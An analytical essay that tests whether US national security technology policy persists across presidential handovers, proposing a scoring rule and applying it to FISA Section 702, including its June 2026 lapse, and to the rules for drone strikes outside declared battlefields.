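# Continuity in US National Security Technology Policy Across Administrations, and What It Predicts for Military AI

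## The claim of continuity and how to test it

A few large agencies buy and run most of the technology that the United States government uses for national security. They include the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. National security technology policy determines whose messages the government may collect, where armed drones may strike, which computer chips companies may sell abroad and how the armed forces may use artificial intelligence (AI). The agencies and most of their staff stay when presidents leave after four or eight years. The four most recent handovers, meaning changes of party in the White House, came in January 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025.

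Many observers hold that what security agencies want from technology changes little when a new party takes the presidency, and that forecasts of the next president's policy should therefore start from "no change".

*National Security and Double Government* (Glennon, 2014) gave the claim its best-known form. Michael Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University, compared George W. Bush with Barack Obama and listed at length the policies Obama had kept or expanded. These included the prison at Guantánamo Bay, missile defense, NSA surveillance and covert drone strikes in Pakistan, which rose to six times the Bush total. Glennon told Tufts Now, the university's magazine, that Obama had campaigned against several of these policies, which makes the comparison a hard test for the view that policy changes with the president. In a shorter essay published by Oxford University Press,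 *From Imperial Presidency to Double Government* (2014), Glennon called such programs "sticky down", meaning easier to grow than to shrink.

Cohen (2018), in *The More Things Change*, found that defense strategy documents were broadly consistent from President Clinton to President Trump. In 2012, for example, the Obama administration dropped the old commitment to be able to fight two wars at once. Leading Republicans fiercely attacked the decision, but Trump's 2018 strategy left it in place. Cohen, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, attributed this consistency to the small circle of people who write the documents, the many audiences each document must satisfy, and congressional budget politics. But keeping a strategy on paper takes little effort, so its survival is weaker evidence of continuity than the survival of a program somebody is trying to end.

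Glennon also made the bolder argument that unelected managers run security policy while the elected branches mostly defer to them, an arrangement he calls "double government". *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, from the University of Virginia's law school, rates that theory only partly correct, since the White House plainly led recent policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Policies could persist even if presidents held all the power, because successive presidents agreed with them, so persistence needs to be tested separately from who is in charge.

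### Starting from past frequency

A baseline forecast is a prediction made before looking at the details of the case. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) borrows an example from the book *Superforecasting*. Asked whether the Renzetti family owns a pet, a good forecaster first finds out what share of American households own one, about 62%, and then adjusts the estimate up or down based on details about the family. The 62% is a base rate, meaning how often something happened or is true in comparable cases. The comparable cases, here American households, are the reference class.

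Without prompting, people use base rates badly. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality sketches, telling one group that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and another group the reverse. Both groups could state the odds for a person picked at random, but once they had a sketch to read, they largely ignored those odds and judged by the description. Training seems to help. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of it improved geopolitical forecasts by 6 to 11%. Beck cites this result in favor of base rates, but the training targeted mental biases in general, so the result doesn't show that base rates account for the whole gain.

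Forecasters often favor the status quo. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs forecasters to give it extra weight because the world mostly changes slowly, especially where people or organizations must agree. In a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses as a test set, 88 of 113 yes-or-no questions ended in "no". That fits the advice but is limited evidence for it, because "no" does not always mean "no change" and most of the questions covered one to eight weeks, far less than a presidential term.

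"Start from no change" is a claim about how often policies survive a change of administration, and that frequency depends heavily on which policies are counted. In 1992, in an example from outside national security, the first President Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, Clinton reversed the order in 1993, the second President Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. A forecaster who counted only orders like that one would expect a reversal at every handover.

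Beck quotes the logician John Venn on the trade-off in choosing a reference class. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely, but it soon contains too few cases to estimate a frequency. A frequency drawn from politics is also not a fixed probability like the share of redheads in a population. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, 5% would be only a sensible starting estimate for next year. Beck advises departing from the base rate when underlying conditions have changed dramatically, as they did with the pandemic. Few forecasters who relied on the previous thirty years foresaw the surge of inflation that followed.

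### Who makes the policy, and how hard it is to undo

Agencies produce most of the options, ask for money and authority, and write the detailed rules. Presidents choose among the options, appoint the people at the top and issue directives. Congress passes the laws and controls the money. Courts can forbid a practice even when the president and the agencies support it. For instance, the Obama administration maintained that the government could track people by GPS without probable cause, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that attaching a tracker to a car is a search. Private companies also have influence because they own much of the technology and can set terms or go to court.

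These actors work through different legal instruments, some much harder to undo than others. The table lists the instruments from hardest to easiest to undo.

| Instrument | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A new act of Congress | The 2018 law behind export controls |
| Statute with a sunset clause | A new act to end it early; nothing at all to end it on its expiry date | Section 702, on surveillance of foreigners abroad |
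| Regulation | Usually public notice, a comment period and reasons that hold up in court | Most agency rules |
| Presidential memorandum | The president's signature | NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security |
| Department directive | The secretary's signature | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons |
| Contract | Notice from the agency that signed it | A purchase of AI software |

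The upper part of this order follows *With the Stroke of a Pen* (Congressional Research Service, 2016), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research office written shortly before Trump first took office. A president cannot repeal a statute alone. Repealing a regulation normally requires the same procedure as making one, including a comment period of generally 30 days or more, and courts have usually rejected attempts to skip that procedure. A new administration can revoke executive orders and informal agency policies immediately. Presidential memoranda, one of the more than 20 kinds of presidential directive counted in Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*, rank with executive orders. The bottom three ranks are close together, and their order reflects only how senior a signature each one needs.

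Two rows need a caution about sunset clauses, which set a date on which a law expires unless Congress renews it. A permanent statute stays in force when Congress deadlocks, but a law with a sunset clause can lapse, as Section 702 did on June 12, 2026. The effect of that lapse was delayed because, as *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains, court approvals already in force remain valid until they expire.

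Export controls, which require a government license to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, are the other exception. They are regulations, but the U.S. Code exempts them from ordinary rulemaking procedure and most court review, and requires only that the president notify two congressional committees in advance. In practice, this makes them more like memoranda. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025), in *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, reported that the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was ending a major rule on AI chips, two days before companies had to start complying, and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

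That a policy is legally easy to reverse is also weak evidence that a president will reverse it. Trump rescinded 78 Biden policies in a single order on his first day back in office, according to PBS's *Trump's Day 1 executive actions* (2025). He could have rescinded NSM-25 with a signature too, but it stood until June 5, 2026, when he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A signed order may also change nothing. Obama ordered the Guantánamo prison closed in his first week in office, and it was still open fifteen years later.

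### The scoring rule

The rule compares two dates at each handover: inauguration day, January 20, and the same day one year later. It scores three things separately.

- Agency preference: what the security agencies ask for, whether or not they get it. The evidence is testimony, budget requests and letters to Congress.
- Power: the program, authority or capability that the government actually holds and uses.
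- Limits: the rules that restrict how a power may be used, including duties to report on it.

Each position gets one of three marks. "Kept" means that its substance is the same, even if the wording is new. "Changed in detail" means that it survives with a different scope, threshold or procedure. "Reversed" means that it was dropped or replaced by its opposite. A new limit on a power that stays in use counts as a change in detail, unless it forbids the power outright. The marks are based on what happened in practice, so Obama's order to close Guantánamo does not count as a reversal on power, because the prison stayed open.

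The three scores are separate because one can change while another stays the same. For example, officials still wanted the Section 702 power after its legal basis lapsed. Shortly before the lapse, military leaders warned that losing Section 702 "would increase risk to the Joint Force", as quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). Five months after the lapse, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General were still asking Congress to restore it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

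A one-year window gives a new administration time to finish a formal rulemaking, and it is short enough that a change probably has something to do with the new president. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. This one includes the Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement but excludes NSPM-11, which came more than sixteen months after the inauguration. Later changes go into a separate log with their date and cause, because events, court rulings and sunset dates can explain them as well as the handover can.

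To illustrate the rule, suppose the Navy runs "Harbor Watch", a system of cameras that recognizes faces in 40 foreign ports. When a president of the other party takes office, a Pentagon directive already requires a human analyst to confirm every match. A year later the Navy is still asking for the full system, Congress has paid for only 25 ports, and the new secretary has scrapped the analyst requirement. Six months after that, a court bars the Navy from keeping pictures of Americans.

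| Harbor Watch | Inauguration day | One year later | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency preference | Navy wants 40 ports | Navy wants 40 ports | Kept |
| Power | 40 ports | 25 ports | Changed in detail |
| Limits | Analyst confirms each match | No such requirement | Reversed |
| Log of later changes | | | Month 18: court restricts storage |

The row for the Navy's requests shows continuity and the row for the analyst shows a rupture, so the overall verdict depends on which row a reader focuses on.

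### What would count against the claim

The claim of continuity fails outright if agencies often drop or reverse their requests within a year of a change of administration. It fails more narrowly if requests persist but powers or limits often reverse. In that case, "no change" would be a fair starting assumption about what agencies want but a poor one about what they are allowed to do. If policies often survive the first year but end in the second or third, the first-year record would also mislead anyone forecasting a whole term.

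A "kept" mark is most informative when a candidate promised to end a policy and then did not. If the incoming president never wanted a change, the policy's survival doesn't show that agencies can make policies last. Agency preference is the easiest score to get wrong, because the president appoints the officials who testify and sign the letters, and a department's public requests may repeat the White House's position. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, and the score could miss changes to limits that nobody outside government can read.

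The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. The four most common examples are warrantless surveillance, drone strikes, chip export controls and encryption, which are well known partly because writers have used them to illustrate continuity. Glennon's list devotes pages to what Obama kept but mentions the end of the CIA's torture program only in a subordinate clause. A program that a new president quietly cancelled in the first month is unlikely to become a standard example. Adding known reversals, such as interrogation, the bulk collection of phone records and landmines, only partly corrects this bias, because those cases were also chosen for their outcomes. The share of these seven policies that were kept therefore can't tell us how often security technology policies in general survive a change of administration.

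## Warrantless surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allowed the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. George W. Bush signed it into law in 2008, and Obama, Trump and Biden each signed a renewal. Congress let it expire in June 2026, although Trump and the intelligence agencies had asked Congress to keep it.

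### How it works

Under FISA's ordinary rules, which date from 1978, the government needs a separate order for each target from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702 drops the individual order when the target is a foreigner outside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the program works like this:

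1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It contains the rules for choosing targets, for handling Americans' information and for searching what the agencies collect.
2. The surveillance court checks those rules and either orders corrections or approves the certification for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The government sends directives to phone, email and cloud companies, which must help. Since 2024 it can also direct most other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, though not hotels, homes or restaurants.
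4. The agencies pick targets by phone number or email address and collect their communications. If a target writes to someone in Chicago, the agencies get that message too, which they call incidental collection.
5. Agencies search the stored messages. An FBI employee may search for an American's name or email address without a warrant, but normally needs approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney, and from the deputy director if the person is a politician or works in the media.

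The program had 349,823 targets in 2025. Congress has long fought mostly over step 5, since the main reform proposals would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans without changing the collection on foreigners.

### From a secret program to a renewable law

After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration began collecting communications in which one party was abroad and one appeared to have ties to a terrorist group. It bypassed FISA, whose procedures it considered too burdensome, and claimed other legal authority. After the press exposed the program in 2005, the administration sought approval from the FISA court. In January 2007 the court let the government judge which communications met these criteria. In May it began requiring court approval for each target, which the administration said had opened an "intelligence gap".

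Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, a 180-day stopgap, and in July 2008 with the law that created Section 702. The 2008 law also shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the secret program.

As a senator, Obama voted against the 2007 stopgap. While seeking the Democratic nomination, he promised to support a filibuster of any bill that gave the phone companies immunity. In July 2008, after securing the nomination, he voted to strip the immunity clause, and when that failed, he voted for the whole bill. Supporters of the continuity thesis often cite this reversal, but it came six months before Obama took office, so pressure from inside the government can't easily explain it.

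| Vote | House Republicans | House Democrats | House total | Senate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 stopgap | 186–2 | 41–181 | 227–183 | 60–28 |
| 2008 law | 188–1 | 105–128 | 293–129 | 69–28 |
| 2012 renewal | 227–7 | 74–111 | 301–118 | 73–23 |
| 2018 renewal | 191–45 | 65–119 | 256–164 | 65–34 |
| 2024 renewal | 126–88 | 147–59 | 273–147 | 60–34 |

Most House Democrats voted against the 2008 law, although the House Intelligence Committee (2023) described it as having "significant bipartisan support". A majority of House Democrats first voted for Section 702 in 2024, under a Democratic president. Republican support in the House fell from 99% in 2008 to 59% in 2024. In 2008, 2018 and 2024, neither party supplied enough votes to pass the law alone, so each vote needed a coalition, whose makeup kept changing.

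The 2012 renewal extended the law for five years without changes. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that showed how the NSA used it. Congress ended a separate program that collected phone records in bulk in 2015, but it renewed Section 702 for six more years in January 2018. On the morning of the House vote, Trump criticized the law on Twitter, writing that it may have been used to surveil his campaign. Less than two hours later he wrote that the country needed it, and he signed the renewal the following week.

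The 2018 law required the Attorney General to adopt rules for searches and limited some FBI searches. In 2024 Congress wrote stricter FBI approval rules into the statute and banned "abouts" collection, which gathers messages that merely mention a target. The same law expanded the power by adding drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and widening the range of companies that must help.

### The argument over warrants

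In April 2024 the House voted on an amendment that would have required a warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies, before agencies searched the collected messages for information about an American. The Biden administration lobbied against it, and it failed on a 212–212 tie. Republicans favored it by 128 to 86, and Democrats opposed it by 126 to 84.

The government can collect these messages without a warrant because the target is a foreigner abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches doesn't protect. Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that this reason no longer applies when an FBI agent searches the messages for an American's name. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress in January that such searches violate basic Fourth Amendment principles and that the FBI does not track all of them. Both the left and the right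 also have a grievance against the FBI, whose staff repeatedly broke its rules when searching for information about the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, as Cappelletti and Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*.

Opponents answer that searching data the government already holds lawfully is not a new search under the Constitution. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it to an FBI agent getting a suspect's tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service without a warrant. CSIS adds that the surveillance court has ruled this way four times and that its appeals court agreed. The tax comparison is imperfect because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government, while people who email a cousin abroad don't expect the government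 to have a copy.

The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a February 2025 federal trial court ruling as the first to hold that the government needs a warrant for each search using an American's details, unless an established exception applies. The case is on appeal.

Officials also argue that requiring a warrant is impractical because it demands probable cause, which investigators often lack early in a case and which makes little sense when the American is the victim of a foreign hacker. According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Opponents of a warrant can point out that the FBI's own rules cut the number, which had already halved before the 2024 law. But 7,413 searches come to about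 20 a day, which makes it harder to argue that judges couldn't review them all.

### How the law lapsed in 2026

Days before the 2024 vote on renewing Section 702, Trump, then a candidate, urged Republicans to "Kill FISA" (JURIST, *Controversy and Change*, 2024). House leaders then cut the proposed renewal from five years to two to win over Republican holdouts. That put the next deadline, April 20, 2026, in the term of whoever won the November 2024 election.

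By then Trump was president and wanted the law renewed for 18 months without changes. Cappelletti and Mascaro reported that the CIA director spoke directly with Republican lawmakers. On the night of April 16 the House leadership offered a five-year extension that would have let only FBI attorneys approve searches for Americans. It failed, and some 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking Trump's 18-month version. Shortly after 2 a.m. the House passed a ten-day extension by voice vote instead, and the Senate agreed later that day.

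On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. The bill added criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written reasons for searches involving Americans, but it did not include a warrant requirement. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), House leaders were merging it with a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve, which the Republican right wing had demanded. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said the Senate could not pass the combined bill.

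Congress instead extended the law by 45 days on April 30, with a House vote of 261 to 111. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has long sought a warrant rule, let the extension through the Senate in exchange for a promise from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to press for publication of a secret March 17 court opinion within 15 days (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). That opinion approved the program for another year but, according to The Washington Times (2026), also raised concerns about the filtering tools agencies used on the raw data. The administration still hadn't published it by late September, when Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it had also missed the legal deadline.

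In early June the committee's chairman, Republican Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, had a three-year compromise ready. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Members of both parties objected to his lack of intelligence experience. PBS NewsHour's *Senate blocks extending key surveillance program following backlash over Trump pick* reported that Warner said the choice had changed the equation. On June 5 the Senate blocked the bill by 47 to 52. Every Democrat except John Fetterman voted against it in protest at Pulte, according to the Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026). The seven Republicans who joined them objected mainly to the spying the law made possible.

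Wyden made another proposal on June 10, a nine-month extension in exchange for a warrant rule. Demand Progress' *Senate Surveillance Hawks Shoot Down Deal to Renew FISA* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns for the rule, reports that Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, ended the offer by objecting. Democrats said they would back a renewal if Trump withdrew Pulte and nominated a permanent director. Trump refused, saying "We can't let them extort us", and asked for a short extension to allow time to fill the post.

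On June 11, the House rejected that extension, which would have run to July 2, by a vote of 198 to 218. It needed a two-thirds majority under an expedited procedure. The Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026) reported that 19 Republicans voted against it and only seven Democrats voted for it. In the Senate, Democrats blocked extensions of one week and three weeks. Section 702 expired on June 12, its first lapse since Congress created it.

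### Why collection continued

A transition clause in the 2008 law keeps the court's one-year approval of March 17 in force despite the lapse, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

Before the lapse, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, predicted that the companies would probably sue. The Congressional Research Service found little legal room for them to refuse. Their protection from customers' lawsuits continues along with the directives, and the court can still hold them in contempt. When the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, the court ruled that directives issued under it still bound the companies.

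If Congress doesn't pass a new law by March 2027, the government will generally have to return to FISA's ordinary rules and show probable cause for each target. Many of the nearly 350,000 targets probably wouldn't qualify, because a foreigner can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power. On June 6 Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A president who signed one would be relying on executive power, as Bush did after 2001.

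### The push after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties began trying to renew it before the new members arrive in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had used the December 2023 defense bill to extend the program for four months. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly, warning that waiting would produce "a very different 702" in early 2027. Warner also wanted a renewal this year, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

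Wyden opposed renewing Section 702 in the closing weeks of the old Congress without major reforms. Twenty-seven advocacy groups urged congressional leaders on November 12 to keep it out of the defense bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators working on the bill's final text had not settled whether it would include a renewal. The question was still open on December 4, the latest date for which the status is known (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*).

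### Scoring the case

| Handover | Agency preference | Power | Limits | Log of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Bush to Obama | Kept | Kept | Kept | 2011: court makes the NSA tighten its handling of Americans' messages |
| 2017, Obama to Trump | Kept | Changed in detail | Changed in detail | 2018–19: court rulings on FBI searches |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | Kept | Kept | Changed in detail | 2024: new search rules, wider reach |
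| 2025, Biden to Trump | Kept | Kept | Kept | June 2026: law lapses, collection continues |

The 2017 row has two changes in detail. In April 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, after breaking the court's rules on them. The new search rules became law on January 19, 2018, one day before the one-year window closed, which means their mark in the table depends heavily on the cut-off date. In 2021 the FBI changed its search system so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had previously been included by default.

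Describing the limits as "kept" in 2025 is debatable. In January 2025 Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the program, leaving it without a quorum. The board can only advise, and the binding rules did not change, but outside scrutiny weakened.

The evidence that agency preference explains the continuity is unusually good for 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence, had introduced a bill in Congress in 2020 to repeal the law that created Section 702, but she announced her support for the program before the Senate confirmed her. Trump himself had called for killing FISA, yet the official request to Congress didn't change.

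Trump's reversal is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. His anger at FISA came largely from the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. The FBI got individual court orders for that surveillance under FISA's ordinary rules and did not rely on Section 702. When Trump said "Kill FISA," he may not have had a considered position on the program that he later asked Congress to renew.

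### Does the lapse refute continuity?

The lapse came almost 17 months after the inauguration, so it goes in the log but doesn't change the marks. This timing is only a technical defense of the marks, because a forecast for a whole term also has to cover the second year.

The agencies did not change their position on renewal, and Trump asked for one at every stage in 2026, though he settled for shorter and shorter ones. House Republicans were less divided than in 2024, when 88 opposed renewal; 19 opposed the short extension in June 2026. The biggest shift was among House Democrats, 147 of whom had voted for the 2024 law. The two bills were different, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the drop in Democratic support is too large for that to explain. Democratic leaders on the intelligence committees were working for a renewal again by November, so the objection seems to have been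 to Pulte and Trump more than to the program.

The lapse fits the view that the agencies and the White House stayed constant while the coalition in Congress broke, but Trump's own decision broke that coalition. Democrats had set a condition for their support, and he chose to keep his choice of acting director rather than prevent a lapse. The program's defenders in the Senate made a similar decision when they turned down a nine-month extension with a warrant requirement. Both refusals were easier because everyone involved knew that collection would continue until March 2027. The vote therefore doesn't show what either side would do if the surveillance were about to stop.

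Since 2008 the law has reached four main expiry dates, and Congress passed multi-year renewals after three of them, twice only after a short extension. That is too few cases for a reliable base rate, and the falling Republican vote suggests that conditions were already changing before Pulte. "No change" has been a good forecast of what the agencies would ask for, but when a power has an expiry date, forecasters also have to consider the votes in Congress, where an unrelated dispute can decide the outcome. If March 17, 2027 passes without a new law or a presidential order, the program will stop, and the log will have its first reversal of the power.

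## Drone strikes outside declared battlefields

Unlike Section 702, which Congress must renew every few years, the power to kill suspected terrorists with drones does not expire. Since 2002 the United States has used armed drones in countries where it is not openly at war, mainly Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Presidents set the rules for these strikes themselves, at first in secret, and the rules have changed after each of the last three changes of administration.

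### Who fires, and on what authority

Armed drones are not autonomous weapon systems, because a remote crew follows a person or vehicle through the drone's cameras and decides when to fire. The CIA and the military run separate campaigns, and the government rarely acknowledges the CIA's. The CIA carried out the first known strike outside a declared battlefield, in Yemen in November 2002, and began striking Pakistan in 2004.

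The main legal basis for these strikes is the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which became law a week after September 11, 2001. It allows force against those responsible for the attacks, and administrations of both parties have read it to cover al-Qaeda's "associated forces" as well. In late 2016 the Obama administration applied that label to all of al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group that did not exist in 2001. Presidents also claim constitutional power as commander in chief. They justify strikes inside another country by citing that government's consent or self-defense.

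Before 2013, strikes went through a long approval process. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when seven decision makers, including the president, had to agree. The host country could also object, and a single objection stopped the operation.

### How many strikes, and how many dead

Groups outside government do most of the counting. New America, a Washington think tank, relies mainly on English-language reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, kept a separate database until 2020, when the monitoring group Airwars took over its work on Yemen. The table combines the Bureau's totals, as archived by Airwars, with figures from Airwars' *Eroding Transparency* (2020) and from New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025)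 and *So This Is What 'America First' Looks Like*.

| President | Pakistan (New America) | Somalia (New America) | Yemen (Bureau, then Airwars) | All three (Bureau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 48 | – | 1 | 57 |
| Obama | 353 | 48 | 158–178 | 563 |
| Trump, first term | 13 | 219 | 230, to October 2020 | – |
| Biden | 0 | 51 | – | – |
| Trump, second term | 0 by June 2025 | over 100 in 2025 | – | – |

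The trackers agree fairly well on the number of strikes. *Obama's Final Drone Strike Data* (Zenko, 2017) counts 540 under Obama, about 4% fewer than the Bureau. The totals include some attacks by jets, cruise missiles and ground troops, because outsiders often can't tell what carried out an attack.

The sources agree much less on deaths. The Bureau's country tables add up to between 3,108 and 4,935 people killed under Obama, including 384 to 807 civilians. The government reported 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 that killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians, figures that Zenko's *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* compares with independent ones. Later totals are less complete. In Somalia, the United States estimated that it killed 120 people in 2023, according to New America's *How Many People Does the U.S. Assess it Killed in Somalia*. New America counted 109 to 174 deaths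 there from the first 34 strikes of 2025 (Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025)).

| Civilian deaths | Highest independent count | Other independent count | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside war zones, 2009–2015 | 380–801 (Bureau) | – | 64–116 |
| Yemen, 2017 to October 2020 | 86–154 (Airwars) | 27–48 (New America) | 4–12 |
| Somalia, 2007 to about 2020 | 71–139 (Airwars) | 10–58 (Bureau) | – |

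Much of the gap between trackers comes from the languages of the sources they use. Airwars searches Arabic news sites and social media for reports from the villages concerned. On November 23, 2017, the military said that a strike in Yemen had killed two Islamic State militants. Local outlets identified the dead as a 25-year-old and a 14-year-old on a motorbike, and some described them as farmers. Local sources can also undercount fighters, since neighbors may have reasons to deny that a dead man was one.

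Trackers also divide events differently. For Yemen in March 2017, the Bureau had five entries, each covering several strikes, while Airwars had 52. So part of the apparent rise in Yemen, from 138 actions in Obama's second term to 230 under Trump, comes from how events were counted. Actions there still increased, since the military declared 133 in 2017 and the Bureau had counted 38 in 2016.

The government has classified intelligence that could make its count more accurate, but it published totals without identifying the strikes behind them, so outsiders cannot check them. The military command responsible for Yemen also told Congress that it had received no reports of civilian casualties there in 2019, a year in which Airwars found three.

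### The rulebooks side by side

The government has published redacted versions of three sets of White House rules: *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) and the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which Biden signed in 2022. It has not published the 2025 directive, so the last column depends on press reports.

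| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 | Biden, 2022 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be targeted | A known person who poses a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans; some other targets, such as vehicle bombs | Targets within a terrorist group that is fighting the US or poses such a threat | A named member of a terrorist group who personally poses such a threat | A wider range of people than senior leaders |
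| Civilian harm | Near certainty that no civilian will die or be injured | Near certainty, but agencies may propose variations | Near certainty, unless the president grants a variance | Unknown |
| Who approves | President approves each plan; agency heads then approve names if all agree | President approves new groups; plans delegate decisions on strikes | President approves each plan and each name | Military commanders |

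Obama's guidance applied outside "areas of active hostilities", the government's term for places it treated as war zones. Before a strike, officials had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat. The president made the decision himself if agency heads disagreed or the target was American. The public saw the full text only in August 2016, when a lawsuit was about to force its release. A month earlier, Obama had ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly totals of strikes and deaths.

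The Trump administration began loosening the rules in the first weeks of 2017 by labeling three Yemeni provinces areas of active hostilities, which let the military strike there without lengthy White House review. New rules later that year applied the threat test to groups rather than individuals, and agencies no longer had to distinguish known leaders from other targets. The new rules kept Obama's wording of the standard for protecting civilians.

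The Trump administration never published the casualty report for 2017, which was due in May 2018. In March 2019 Trump revoked the requirement to publish these reports, citing the annual reports that Congress had required from the Pentagon since 2018. The Pentagon's reports cover the military but not the CIA, and the one issued in 2020 did not give the number of strikes in Yemen in 2019.

Biden brought back White House approval for strikes immediately after taking office, according to The Week's *Biden nearly ended the drone war, and nobody noticed*. His 2022 memorandum made this requirement permanent and required the president to approve targets by name. Trump's rules formally lapsed only as agencies adopted new plans for each country.

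In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that undid much of this. CBS News reported that it gave commanders more freedom to choose targets, and Hegseth replied "Correct" to the story on social media. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reported that commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington. One defense official told CBS that Biden's rules had been carbon copies of Obama's. The official expected the new rules to weaken terrorist groups faster but also to raise the risk of killing civilians.

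All three published rulebooks limited officials below the president but let the president waive the limits. The 2013 guidance let him approve any lawful strike outside its terms, the 2017 rules reserved the same right, and Biden's rules let him grant variances.

### Suspected drug boats

In September 2025 the military began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. The strike of November 30, 2026 was the 73rd it had disclosed. The campaign has killed at least 246 people by the Associated Press's count and at least 249 by UPI's, both cited in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The counts are close because the military announces each strike, often with video, though it rarely names the dead or gives evidence for its claims.

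The administration bases this campaign on the president's constitutional powers, self-defense and a classified Justice Department opinion, not the 2001 authorization. Turse (2025) reports in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People in Ongoing Spree* that the administration claims to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels it has designated as terrorist organizations. Legal experts and members of Congress from both parties call the strikes illegal killings, because the military may not deliberately target civilians, even suspected criminals, who pose no imminent threat of violence. Earlier administrations treated smuggling as a crime and arrested suspects.

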